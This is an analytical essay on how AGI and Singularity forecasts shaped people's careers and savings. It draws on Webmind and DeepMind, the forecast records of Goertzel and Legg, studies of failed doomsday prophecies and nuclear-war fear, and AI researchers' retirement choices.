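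In a July 2001 post to the Extropians list, Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, cited Kurzweil's graphs to defend his optimism about life extension. He thought the graphs might be conservative, because DNA sequencing was advancing faster than projected. A member posting as Reason answered that reading DNA faster was not the same as understanding it. He thought past forecasts of this kind had been too unreliable to trust with his life, so he would rather work to reduce the risk than accept it.

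Adopting healthier habits to live until the predicted date is a sensible way to use an uncertain forecast. The less a decision would hurt someone if the forecast is wrong, the less confidence it requires. Most people are better off exercising regularly or giving up smoking even if the singularity doesn't arrive in 2032, so they don't need any confidence in that date to justify doing either.

The argument does not extend to every treatment that might help. Suppose an experimental drug is equally likely to raise or lower a person's chance of reaching 2032 by two percentage points. The average effect is zero whether the person expects to live ten years after 2032 or a thousand, because a longer future increases the possible gain and the possible loss equally. The same applies to a severe diet or to taking many supplements whose combined effects nobody has tested.

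Looking after one's health makes neglecting a pension riskier. Someone who exercises for decades to live until 2045, but stops saving because they expect the singularity then, may reach that year in good health with many more years to pay for.

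## Careers in early AGI companies: Webmind and DeepMind

Ben Goertzel spent the late 1990s hiring people to build the first truly intelligent computer program. His company, Webmind Inc., had 130 employees at its peak and closed in April 2001 with the program unfinished. Shane Legg, who had worked there, later earned a doctorate and co-founded DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014. Both men expected human-level AI within a few decades at most and made careers of trying to build it.

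### A thinking machine, with products on the side

In late 1996 Goertzel was a research fellow in Perth, Australia. Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, came across his writing about a "global brain", an intelligence he thought would emerge from the internet. In an early essay, he expected this to happen over "the next couple decades". He believed a program able to read and understand the web would help bring this about, and in early 1997 he moved back to the United States to build one.

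*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after the company closed, frankly describes what followed. The first money came from Pazer's family in early 1998 and covered only a few months. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* then brought in cash from wealthy readers. More than once, new money arrived a couple of hours before payroll was due. One venture capitalist told investors that they would either become incredibly rich or have a good story about a swindle to tell at parties. That was a fair bet for people with money to spare, but the employees were risking years of their working lives.

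The program was to consist of many small "agents" that recognised patterns in one another and created new agents. Goertzel expected intelligence to emerge from their interaction, much as he thought it did in the brain. Meanwhile the company would sell simpler products based on parts of the same code. In a trade report from the time, Rogers described the first of these, which would read the news to help predict financial markets. The company's linguist, Karin Verspoor, explained the larger ambition in Princeton Info's *Artificial IQ*. She said that writing knowledge into a system by hand leads to a dead end unless the system can also learn for itself.

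Webmind drew on the same circle of people as the Extropians list. In March 1999 Sasha Chislenko asked the list for a review of Goertzel's new book, preferably a positive one, because "Ben is my boss". Yudkowsky replied that the Webmind design looked a lot like his own best idea from two or three years earlier, which he meant as high praise.

### Almost finished

In 1999 the parts of the program began to work together, and the team thought it was close to creating real intelligence. Then the code became too complicated to manage, and engineers in Brazil had to rewrite the core. By the end of 2000 the team again believed it was close and only had to teach the program, the way people teach a baby. But the version it completed in early 2001 ran hundreds of times too slowly to teach. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, and the program was too slow for anyone to run enough experiments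 to find the right settings.

Goertzel still called the machine three-quarters finished. Nobody can measure that for a kind of machine that has never been built, because the remaining work may include unforeseen problems. By his own account, his team had run into a new problem each time it thought it was almost done.

Webmind ran out of money. Its market predictor was hard to sell because buyers had met too many frauds, and its document-sorting software had few customers. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest, but it withdrew after eight months of negotiation. According to a statement from Webmind Inc., the two sides were arranging the transfer of the money when it withdrew. Part of a replacement deal also fell through, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

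Goertzel thought the company would have survived if the investor had paid, but he called blaming luck alone a "cop-out". He regretted the weak marketing and wished he had raised five years of funding at the start. He did not think slow progress on AI had doomed the business, and pointed to Cyc, a project that had been writing down common-sense knowledge since 1984 and was still going despite having achieved little.

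Employees had at least earned salaries while the company lasted, but some had come to New York on work visas and now risked deportation. Two programmers left to build thinking machines of their own. One expected to finish in three months, working alone in his apartment in Bulgaria, while the other expected to take years.

A few dozen Brazilians and a handful of Americans kept working on the original program without pay. Some planned to work full-time, living on savings or a spouse's income. Goertzel compared them to engineers who lose their funding when their rocket lacks only its nose cone. The forecast mattered a great deal to them, because many could go nine months without pay but few could go much longer than two years.

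### Goertzel's dates

Goertzel estimated in *Webmind* (2001), an article from the month the company closed, that the remaining team could finish a first version in 9 to 24 months if it found funding. This version would hold intelligent conversations but be much less intelligent than a person overall. A version that could compete with humans might follow within a couple of years, and one dramatically smarter than humans a few years after that.

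| When he or the company gave the date | What they expected | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2001 | Completed program with human-level intelligence | Mid-2002 | Missed |
| April 2001, if funded | First version, able to converse | January 2002 to April 2003 | Missed, without the funding |
| April 2001, if funded | Version competitive with humans | About 2004 to 2005 | Missed, without the funding |
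| 2014, in a book title | The Singularity, "If We Really Really Try" | 2024 | Missed |
| 2024, at a conference | Human-level AGI | 2027 to 2032 | Open |

Three of these forecasts were conditional, so their failure does not strictly refute them. But someone deciding whether to work without pay needs to know how likely the conditions are to be met. If a team predicts a result in "two years, if funded" and has a one in ten chance of funding, the result probably won't come within two years.

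By October 2007, people regularly complained about Goertzel's optimism. A commenter called "Utilitarian" summarized what he took to be the views of the blogger behind Dale (2007), *The Superlative Summary*, a post on a blog critical of transhumanism. One was that Goertzel and Peter Voss, another entrepreneur trying to build AGI, often made extreme claims about what was nearly practical and had been "visibly miscalibrated for years". The commenter, who was sympathetic to AI research, agreed, and added that most people's error bars are too narrow and that everyone should widen them. He quoted no forecasts by either man, so we can't check the charge against Voss from the comment alone. The dates Goertzel predicted in 2001 support the charge against Goertzel.

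The commenter also agreed with a broader complaint that transhumanists gave too little weight to the doubts of mainstream scientists. Goertzel's 2001 article shows how this could happen. He quoted Voss's estimate that 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest thought it impossible or very distant, 80% of those remaining worked on narrow projects anyway, and 80% of the few left had the wrong theory. That leaves 16 researchers in every 10,000. Goertzel thought this explained why nobody had built a real AI yet, but it could equally have been a warning that most of the field knew how hard the problem was.

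Neither man is known to have replied directly to the 2007 criticism, but Goertzel has explained the delays elsewhere. Goertzel (2016) blamed years of slow progress on "resource limitations" and thought his work was starting to move faster. He cited Google's purchase of DeepMind as a sign that money was becoming easier to find. In Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), he again blamed a lack of funding, along with computing infrastructure unsuited to AGI.

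There is much truth in this, since the companies that lead the field today spend far more on computers than Webmind ever raised. But in 2001 Goertzel wrote that hardware was already "barely adequate" for a complete AI system. If computing power turned out to be one of the main obstacles, that was a mistake in the original forecast and not just bad luck with investors.

His career survived it. In June 2001 he was already seeking money for Cognitive Bioscience, whose *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001) proposed to analyse gene and protein data with about a dozen former Webmind staff. An undated biography, *Ben Goertzel*, lists him as director of research at the Singularity Institute and head of Biomind, which licensed its software to American government health agencies. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence*, Dambrot (2011) introduced him as the leader of OpenCog, an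 open-source AGI project.

He now runs several organisations, including the SingularityNET Foundation and the AGI Society, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*. In an undated interview with UX Magazine, he said that the infrastructure for Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, was finally working at scale. He has spent about thirty years on the work he wanted to do, but he has not built the machine he expected to finish in the early 2000s.

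### Legg's forecast

After Webmind, Legg did a doctorate in Switzerland, with a thesis called *Machine Superintelligence*, and then joined a neuroscience unit at University College London. He stayed in touch with Goertzel and suggested "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a book Goertzel was editing.

On 7 December 2009, Legg published his yearly review of his own predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. This time he worked out a probability for each period. The most likely date was still about 2025, but the probability-weighted mean was 2028 because he thought there was a fair chance that AGI would not arrive until the 2030s. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

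He gave two main reasons. Supercomputers had become faster at a steady exponential rate for decades, and he expected them to reach 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020, so he concluded that a lack of computing power probably wouldn't hold AGI back. Finding the right algorithms was the harder problem, but he was encouraged by neuroscience, which suggested that the brain learned from reward in ways that computer scientists already partly understood. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack", but guessed that artificial networks able to do its job would appear within ten years.

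The first supercomputer officially passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, two years late. Legg was broadly right that large networks trained on data would become very powerful, although the methods he listed in 2009 were not the ones that produced language models.

The blogger Al Fin (2009) argued in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so faster computers would not lead to it, and that most of the optimistic dates in the 2020s would probably be wrong. Legg was also optimistic compared with others in his own field. In a survey at an AGI conference that year, the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, according to a summary by AI Impacts. The survey had only 21 respondents, and people who attend such conferences are likely to be optimistic already.

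At the end of 2011 Legg kept the same mode and mean and specified a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. This is enough to work out the date by which he thought AGI as likely as not. Counting in years from the start of 2012,

mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 13 and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 16.

Dividing the second by the first gives e^(3σ²/2) = 16/13, so σ is about 0.37. The median, e^μ, is then about 15 years, or roughly the start of 2027.

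He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, a single system that had learned basic vision, sound, movement and language. No system clearly did all of this by then. DeepMind's Gato could chat, describe pictures and control a robot arm, but it appeared in 2022 and did not handle sound.

#### What he says now

Legg has hardly changed his predicted date. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, as IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reported. He gave the same odds to the broadcaster Hannah Fry in an interview that Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* dates to December 2025. That estimate was for "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains as a system that can do the mental work most people typically do.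 Full AGI, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would take another three to six years. AIgazine reports that he has been hiring a senior economist to study the economy after AGI.

Keeping the same date for sixteen years, which Frontier Voices praises as consistency, requires growing confidence that AGI will arrive in the time left. Legg's 2011 curve gave a 57% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025 and, if it did not, about a 36% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028. His 50% estimate was therefore more optimistic than his old forecast, unless he had an easier target in mind. "Roughly human level" in 2009 may have meant more than "minimal AGI" does now.

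The year Legg considered most likely for AGI has passed, and he was evidently still waiting for it at the end of that year. His 90% range runs for another ten years. Even then, people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived, since Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny it had happened when it did.

### Why Legg did not need the date

Legg did not say in the 2009 post that he had chosen his career because of the forecast, so he is a less certain case than Goertzel, who said he moved countries to build his machine. But Legg's career fits his forecast well. If the 10% of probability outside his range was split evenly, he gave AGI about a 5% chance of arriving before 2018. By his own reckoning, a company founded in 2010 would probably fail if it had to finish AGI within eight years, so it needed to produce something valuable on the way.

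By 2013 DeepMind had a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Google bought the company the following year for about half a billion dollars, by Goertzel's figure. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and in 2024 two of its scientists shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins. None of this depended on AGI arriving in 2025 or 2028. Legg had a doctorate and knew machine learning well, so he could probably have found good work even if DeepMind had closed in 2013.

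DeepMind was less clearly the better business in its early years. Like Webmind, it had little to sell and relied on investors, including Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, who believed in a distant goal. Webmind ran short of money as the technology market collapsed, whereas DeepMind was looking for a buyer just as large companies had started to compete for experts in neural networks. If the market had crashed in 2013, the two companies' histories might look much more alike.

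The difference is clearer for individuals. A salaried Webmind programmer and a volunteer who lived on savings after April 2001 may have believed the same forecast, but the volunteer was relying much more on the program working soon. The programmer gained experience that other employers would pay for, even though the company failed.

This judgment is only about careers. A job can reward the person who does it and still make the world more dangerous, and Yudkowsky now objects to building superintelligence because of that danger.

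### The employees nobody wrote about

Legg's success is very weak evidence of how someone who joined an AGI company in 2000 was likely to fare. People know his story because DeepMind succeeded, and they know Goertzel's because he kept writing. Most of Webmind's other employees left no public account of what they gave up for the job or what it led to. The easiest to trace are academics such as Verspoor, who became a professor in Melbourne, and Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, who later taught at Temple University in Philadelphia. Universities publish their staff's careers, so even this small group over-represents people who did well.

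Suppose 1,000 people join such companies and ten become famous. Journalists write about all ten and roughly ten of the other 990. A reader then finds about twenty stories, half of them about successes, although the real success rate is 1%.

Webmind and DeepMind don't show how often joining an early AGI company worked out. They are two companies out of an unknown number, and they aren't independent, since Legg worked at both. If he counts as a success for DeepMind, he also counts as a former Webmind employee who did extremely well, out of at least 130. To find out whether the others chose wisely, someone would need to trace everyone on Webmind's payroll and compare them with similar programmers who took ordinary jobs in the same years. Many of those programmers probably lost their jobs in 2001 too.

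## What studies of other dated predictions measured

Nobody has traced Webmind's employees, and most of the evidence about people who planned around the Singularity is a few emails and blog posts. Researchers have better data on other people who expected the world to end or change completely. In the clearest measurement, made in May 2011, economists offered money to people who expected Judgment Day within two weeks.

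### Five dollars now or $500 later

Harold Camping, president of the Christian network Family Radio, taught that God would take the saved up to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the Earth on 21 October, after five months of chaos for everyone left behind. The network spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in over 40 countries. Reporters found followers who were emptying their bank accounts or winding down their businesses.

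In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested Camping's followers in private, because people sometimes profess a belief, or even make sacrifices for it, to impress their group. On 8 and 15 May they set up a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, and offered people a choice between $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks. A true believer would expect to have no use for the later payment, whether in heaven or in the chaos on Earth. The researchers made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, whose members also expected Judgment Day but did not believe anyone could know the date.

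From a list of 50 amounts between $1 and $500, each participant circled those they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. A coin toss decided whether their choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of the 50 amounts from a bag. Participants who had circled that amount received a post-dated cheque for it, and the others received $5 immediately. Nobody could gain by exaggerating, because their choices did not affect which amount was drawn.

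Of the 23 followers in the analysis, 22 would not wait for any amount up to $500, and the other would wait for $200. The typical Adventist among the 29 would wait for $7, and so was about as impatient as people usually are in laboratory studies.

These figures give a rough minimum for how sure the followers were of the prophecy. If a follower was as impatient as the typical Adventist and thought the world had a probability *p* of continuing, a later payment of $*X* was worth taking when *pX* was at least $7. Someone who refused $500 must have put *p* below 7/500, or 1.4%, making them at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. The follower who would wait for $200 was about 96.5% sure.

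By contrast, Econlib (2013) suggested that many doomsday prophets do not believe their own predictions deep down, since few of those who warn that oil is about to run out buy oil futures. That may be true of some prophets, but Camping's followers evidently meant what they said, though the experiment did not test Camping himself.

The exact percentage is less reliable than the general finding. About half the people who read the consent form declined to take part, and some others objected that the study resembled gambling or working on the Sabbath. The objectors were probably stricter believers, so their absence should not have inflated the result. The small stakes are a bigger problem. The choice had a 50% chance of counting for some participants and a 6% chance for others. By the researchers' figures, refusing every later payment cost the first group about $37 each on average and the second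 group less than $5. A follower with a few doubts might have given up that much to avoid betting against God. The two groups made much the same choices, but ethics rules prevented the researchers from trying larger sums.

Augenblick and colleagues interpreted the results as evidence that people choose their beliefs. In their model, heaven rewards only complete faith, so a person who is already fairly convinced has a reason to suppress any doubt. Making faith more expensive should then turn some borderline believers into sceptics, but the experiment found no sign of this. The researchers suggested that nobody in their small sample was near the borderline. Camping may also simply have persuaded his followers, since the experiment measured how strongly they believed but did not establish why.

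The Adventists gave Judgment Day, on average, about a 40% chance of coming in their lifetimes. Their willingness to wait four weeks for a few extra dollars was consistent with that belief, because a 40% chance spread over 40 years is about one in a thousand for any four-week period. For the same reason, the experiment would have revealed little about most Extropians, whose forecasts covered decades. Someone who thought there was an even chance that money would be worthless in ten years should want twice the repayment they would otherwise ask for on a ten-year loan. That adds only about seven percentage points a year to the interest rate, and an impatient person who had never heard of the Singularity might ask for as much.

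Several of the followers who took part said they were making financial decisions like those in the news reports. The researchers had promised anonymity and could not contact them again to find out how those decisions turned out. Instead, they studied 1,538 messages from an online forum for believers, posted in the month before and the month after the date. Two hours after the Rapture was predicted to begin, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator had not accounted for daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new deadlines until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

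### What happened when the saucers did not come

*When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, made a famous claim about what believers do after such a disappointment. The psychologists had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and thought flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her closest followers, had just lost his job at a university health centre for promoting her teachings.

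No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that God had cancelled the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the members had avoided publicity before the date but now sought it. *When Prophecy Fails* argued that people who are committed to a belief and have other believers around them will often hold it more firmly after events disprove it, and will try to convert others because each convert makes the belief seem more reasonable. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one another or with one's actions.

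In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the book's central claim was false and that its authors knew it. He found that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin's messages had included instructions to spread the news, Laughead had written to editors, and a UFO magazine had printed his letters. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing" at the house.

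Kelly also compares two conversations with visitors. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier expected time, Martin spent about an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant. *When Prophecy Fails* treated the first conversation as part of a quiet period and the second as energetic recruiting.

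The researchers had also interfered with what they were studying. The group believed that Riecken had a special spiritual rank, and he played along. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had cut every bridge and "can't afford to doubt". His reply describes how sacrifices can trap a believer, but he gave it to comfort a man who was deceiving him. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that.

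The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She kept teaching for decades under another name, but Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled.

Part of the original account still holds. Kelly accepts that members kept believing for several days, and that Martin and the Laugheads continued to believe in messages from space. He presents their later statements as retreats, but Laughead's suggestion that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted" also reinterprets a failed prediction, one of the responses predicted in the 1956 book. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reported that some people were not convinced that Kelly had completely overturned the book. Many later experiments also support the theory of cognitive dissonance, so it doesn't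 depend on this one group.

The claim that believers recruit harder after a failed prophecy has less support. Kelly cites a 1962 study of Pentecostals who did not recruit harder after their predicted apocalypse failed to arrive, and two studies in which Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed dates. According to Liberty Unbound, the Witnesses lost many members after 1925 and 1975, though the movement continued. Kelly adds that scholars who say religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy have mostly studied groups that lasted long enough to be noticed. Judging early AGI careers by famous AI founders would similarly leave out people whose careers went unnoticed.

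The Singularity Institute grew after 2010, but by then it had given up its original plan, so its growth should not be attributed to failed predictions making believers more zealous.

### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Nuclear war has no predicted date, so fear of it is closer to the belief that the Singularity has a fair chance of arriving in the next few decades. The economist Joel Slemrod suggested that people who feared a war would save less because they would expect less time to enjoy their savings. He tested this in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) by adding measures of how great the threat seemed to a standard statistical model of American saving since the Second World War. One measure used the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how near it thinks the world is to catastrophe.

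*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) extended the comparison to nineteen countries. Americans had unusually high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest saving rates in the industrialised world, which fits the theory. But countries also differ in pensions, taxes and access to credit, and nineteen are too few to separate all these influences. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the evidence up to then was not conclusive, and nobody had designed a survey to test the idea.

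*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992), a grant-funded study, used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be spending existing savings. The relationship remained statistically significant after adjustment for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. This means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, not that the effect was large.

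Opinion polls allow a rough estimate of how much fear of war might have reduced saving. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989 only 29% did. In the simple model of retirement saving described earlier, a person who sees a 50% chance that savings will be useless saves a third less than someone who sees none. If everyone in those percentages had saved a third less, and nobody else had changed their saving, the fall in fear would have raised total saving by about 9%. But the American personal saving rate was lower in 1989 than in 1983. Rising share prices and easier credit also affected saving in those years, so fear may still have mattered, but it was clearly not the main influence.

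Even with interviews, it is hard to establish that fear of war causes people to save less. Someone who is gloomy or short of money may both expect a war and save little, and questionnaires measure gloom and hardship only roughly. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be more afraid of nuclear war and then track their savings for ten years. People can also tell an interviewer that war is likely without giving anything up, whereas Camping's followers gave up real money, though not much. The studies make it plausible that fear of catastrophe reduces saving somewhat, but they can't show that it led any particular person to stop saving.

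### How far the comparison with religion goes

William Miller's followers, the Millerites, expected Judgment Day in 1843 and then in 1844. Fox used them as a warning in his essay on investing for the Singularity. Many sold their possessions before 22 October 1844, which he thought made no sense because neither money nor goods would be of any use afterwards. His criticism is fair if they wanted to keep the money. But it is reasonable for a person who expects to meet God to sell a farm to pay debts or help the poor, although those who did so had still lost their land after the date passed.

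Members of the Extropians list themselves noticed the resemblance to Singularity forecasts. In a May 2001 discussion of sects and the end of the world, Anders Sandberg complained that this way of thinking "blocks critical thinking". He thought the idea that nobody could know anything about life after the Singularity had become an excuse for laziness. He also disliked the belief that a tiny group would start the change, and expected a broad "swell" across society instead. Samantha Atkins partly agreed, but *Repent, for the End of the World is near* (Atkins 2001) also urged people to get on with "preparing the way" for what was coming, a phrase that sounds biblical. A year later, Dave Sill compared the Singularity to the Second Coming.

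The two kinds of group had several features in common. Each was a small group that had a date or range of dates and thought it understood something almost everyone else had missed, and in each, ordinary plans such as saving for a pension seemed to lose their point. But they differed over who would benefit. Laughead told visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved, while Yudkowsky wanted his superintelligence to save all six billion, including people who had never heard of it. Singularity forecasters also didn't promise a reward for faith. In Augenblick and colleagues' model, that reward is what pushes a fairly convinced person into certainty.

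Some forecasters also stated how unsure they were. Yudkowsky gave probabilities for nanotechnology in 1999, and Shane Legg gave a full probability distribution for AGI, while Camping said there was "no longer any question" about 2011. But most early Singularity forecasts had no probabilities attached, and some religious forecasters were uncertain too, including the Adventists and, in 1992, Camping himself. His book that year, *1994?*, offered September 1994 only as a possible date.

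A stronger objection to the comparison is that people could check some of the reasoning behind the singularity forecasts in advance. Camping placed Noah's flood in 4990 BC, combined God's warning to Noah that rain would come in seven days with a verse that likens a day to a thousand years, and arrived at 2011. Nothing observable before 21 May would have counted against this. Legg's forecast depended partly on supercomputers reaching a certain speed by 2020, so people could check that part long before 2025. Robin Hanson could also use the history of economic growth to argue against Vinge, and other members could weigh his figures. Goertzel's estimates were much harder to check, because nobody outside his team could tell how close Webmind was to thinking.

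Augenblick and colleagues point out that scientists also protect a central theory by giving up a secondary assumption when a prediction fails, so changing the date after a failure does not by itself show that a belief is religious. But the failure should still reduce confidence in the theory. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one implying an 80% chance of AGI by 2015 and the other a 10% chance. If 2015 passes without AGI, the first theory's probability should fall from 50% to about 18%. The believers on the forum moved the predicted time of the Rapture by a few hours and showed no loss of confidence in Camping's method. Goertzel repeatedly concluded that his program was nearly finished, which looks similar. Yudkowsky, by contrast, gave up his belief that a superintelligence would naturally be good, even though that change undermined the purpose of his plan.

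The comparison is weakest for how people handled their money. In the same saving model, someone who is 98.6% sure that money is about to become useless should save only 1.4% of their income, so a follower of Camping who emptied a bank account acted consistently with their beliefs. The forum user who expected the Singularity or an economic upheaval within 30 years kept paying into his 401(k), and Dan Fabulich asked for advice before committing himself to anything, so both allowed for the possibility that the forecast was wrong.

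## What people with short timelines do now

In 2011, Joshua Fox wrote that employees of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, had no retirement savings plan. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, does not save for retirement. He has a 401(k) from an earlier job at Google, but told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, "I haven't contributed for a decade." IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* dates the interview to October 2026.

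Many people in AI research, including Soares, have short timelines, meaning they believe human-level or superhuman AI will probably arrive within about ten years. They face the choices that Curt Adams and Dan Fabulich raised on the Extropians list, and some have said publicly what they chose.

### Pensions

Soares has gone a decade without making retirement contributions, so his decision dates from about 2016, although the headline of Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* makes it sound recent. Part of the gap would have happened anyway, because nobody can keep paying into a former employer's 401(k). To keep saving, he would have had to open another account, and he evidently chose not to. The article quotes the reason he gave *The Atlantic* in 2025: "I just don't expect the world to be around."

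Soares puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 50%. In the simple savings model described earlier, someone who sees a 50% chance that their savings will be useless would save a third less, but wouldn't stop saving. But if Soares is 20 or 30 years from retirement, his estimate of the chance that he'll never need the money must be higher than his ten-year figure.

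Other well-known researchers give much lower odds. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* cites estimates for the next decade of about 10% from neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 10% from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. At 10%, the best savings rate in the model falls only from 50% of income to 47%. Someone who trusts Hinton's figure therefore has almost no reason to cut their pension contributions because of extinction, though they might still expect, as Elon Musk does, that AI will make everyone rich enough not to need a pension.

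Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had a different reason for not paying into his 401(k). In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), he said he saw a substantial risk of catastrophe and wanted access to his money if one came, which assumes he would survive it. Tangermann overstated Hendrycks's view by writing that he expects humanity to be gone by his retirement. Hendrycks had told *The Atlantic* that he expected full automation by then, if people were still around.

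Some people have reduced their pension contributions without stopping them. *no one in my org puts money in their pension* (2024) is a memoir on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Its title comes from a London party in 2022, where a researcher who worked on making AI do what people intend told the writer that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension. If he meant the legal minimum for people who stay in a British workplace scheme, the title exaggerates, because his colleagues and their employer were still putting in, between them, at least 8% of their earnings within a set band. A worker who opts out altogether also loses the employer's contribution.

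Several readers of the memoir replied that they still paid into their pensions. Another regretted having put any money into "super", the Australian equivalent, after Google released the Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in the same week. The reader's middle estimate for advanced AI had hardly moved, but very late dates now seemed less likely. The reader was right to focus on late dates, because those matter most for a pension, but two product announcements are weak evidence for ruling them out.

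Elsewhere on the forum, one person reported opting out of workplace pensions. Another, whose timelines had shortened by about 20 years in a few months, compared the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis and sought counselling. This person still saved for retirement but spent more freely and threw more parties.

People described similar compromises in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong thread from about 2022. One man had lived as cheaply as possible in his twenties so that he could retire early, but had since started spending his money. Another respondent was planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand but kept saving because having no nest egg would make them anxious. This person had also given up being a "health nut" and no longer cared about the risk of dying from Covid or in a car. Ray Kurzweil looks after his health so that he can live to see the Singularity,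 whereas this respondent expected AI to make the effort pointless. Ignoring the risk of dying in a car makes little sense, since driving carefully takes almost no effort.

These threads can't show how common any of this is, because people who have changed nothing have little reason to answer, and LessWrong readers take AI forecasts unusually seriously. The London writer came a little closer to a survey in June 2023, when about 70 people attended an event on AI governance and put notes on a wall chart as they arrived. The largest cluster was around a 25% chance of catastrophe and about 20 years until artificial general intelligence. The second largest was around 75% and seven years. The chart did not record what anyone had done in response. To measure the effect on saving, researchers would need something like Russett and Slemrod's telephone interviews about nuclear war, with a random sample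 and questions about both people's forecasts and their savings.

### Kaufman's case for ordinary planning

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the effective altruism movement, wrote in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (jefftk, 2024) that he sometimes talked to people who avoided retirement accounts because of AI. They thought AI would probably go so well that they wouldn't need the money or so badly that everyone would die, so they kept their savings where they could reach them. Kaufman answered that even for someone especially optimistic or pessimistic, the chance of wanting money at retirement is large enough to plan for.

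Kaufman argues that people should choose the account that does best if AI changes less than expected, because the choice won't matter if everyone is dead or everyone is rich. Peter Thiel reasoned similarly in 2007 when he ignored the end of the world in choosing investments, but Kaufman also ignores futures in which everyone is rich.

Suppose a woman of 35 has $10,000 to invest at 7% a year. She can use an ordinary account and pay 15% tax on the gains when she sells, or a Roth account, an American retirement account in which the gains are tax-free if she waits until she is 59½. If she leaves the money invested until 65, it grows to about $76,100, and the Roth account saves her about $9,900 in tax. If she needs all of it at 45, it has grown to about $19,700. She can withdraw her original $10,000 from the Roth account without tax or penalty, but she might owe 22% income tax and a 10% penalty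 on the gains, which would leave her about $1,600 worse off than with the ordinary account. Her estimate of the chance of extinction does not affect the comparison, because neither account would be of use to her if humanity went extinct.

Kaufman thought retirement savings were less restricted than people assumed. In a comment on the London memoir, he listed ways to access them early, including a series of fixed yearly withdrawals, and pointed out that American law protects retirement accounts in bankruptcy and in some lawsuits. Someone else objected that the fixed withdrawals are rarely a good idea, since people who start them can't stop at will and may face a severe penalty for missing one.

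A more serious objection is that people can safely ignore the extreme futures only if preparing for the ordinary one leaves them no worse off in the others. Moving savings between accounts involves almost no sacrifice, but saving the money in the first place means giving something up now. A person who cancels a holiday in 2026 and dies in 2032 never gets it back. Years spent on a degree or apart from one's family are lost in the same way. Kaufman's argument is therefore convincing about where to keep savings, but people deciding how much to save or how to spend their time need to know how likely the extreme futures are.

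One forum writer has proposed that people who see an X% chance that AI will not have transformed the world by the time they retire should save X% of what they otherwise would. At even odds, this rule gives half the usual amount, while the savings model gives two thirds. The writer's own first calculations also came out somewhat higher than the rule.

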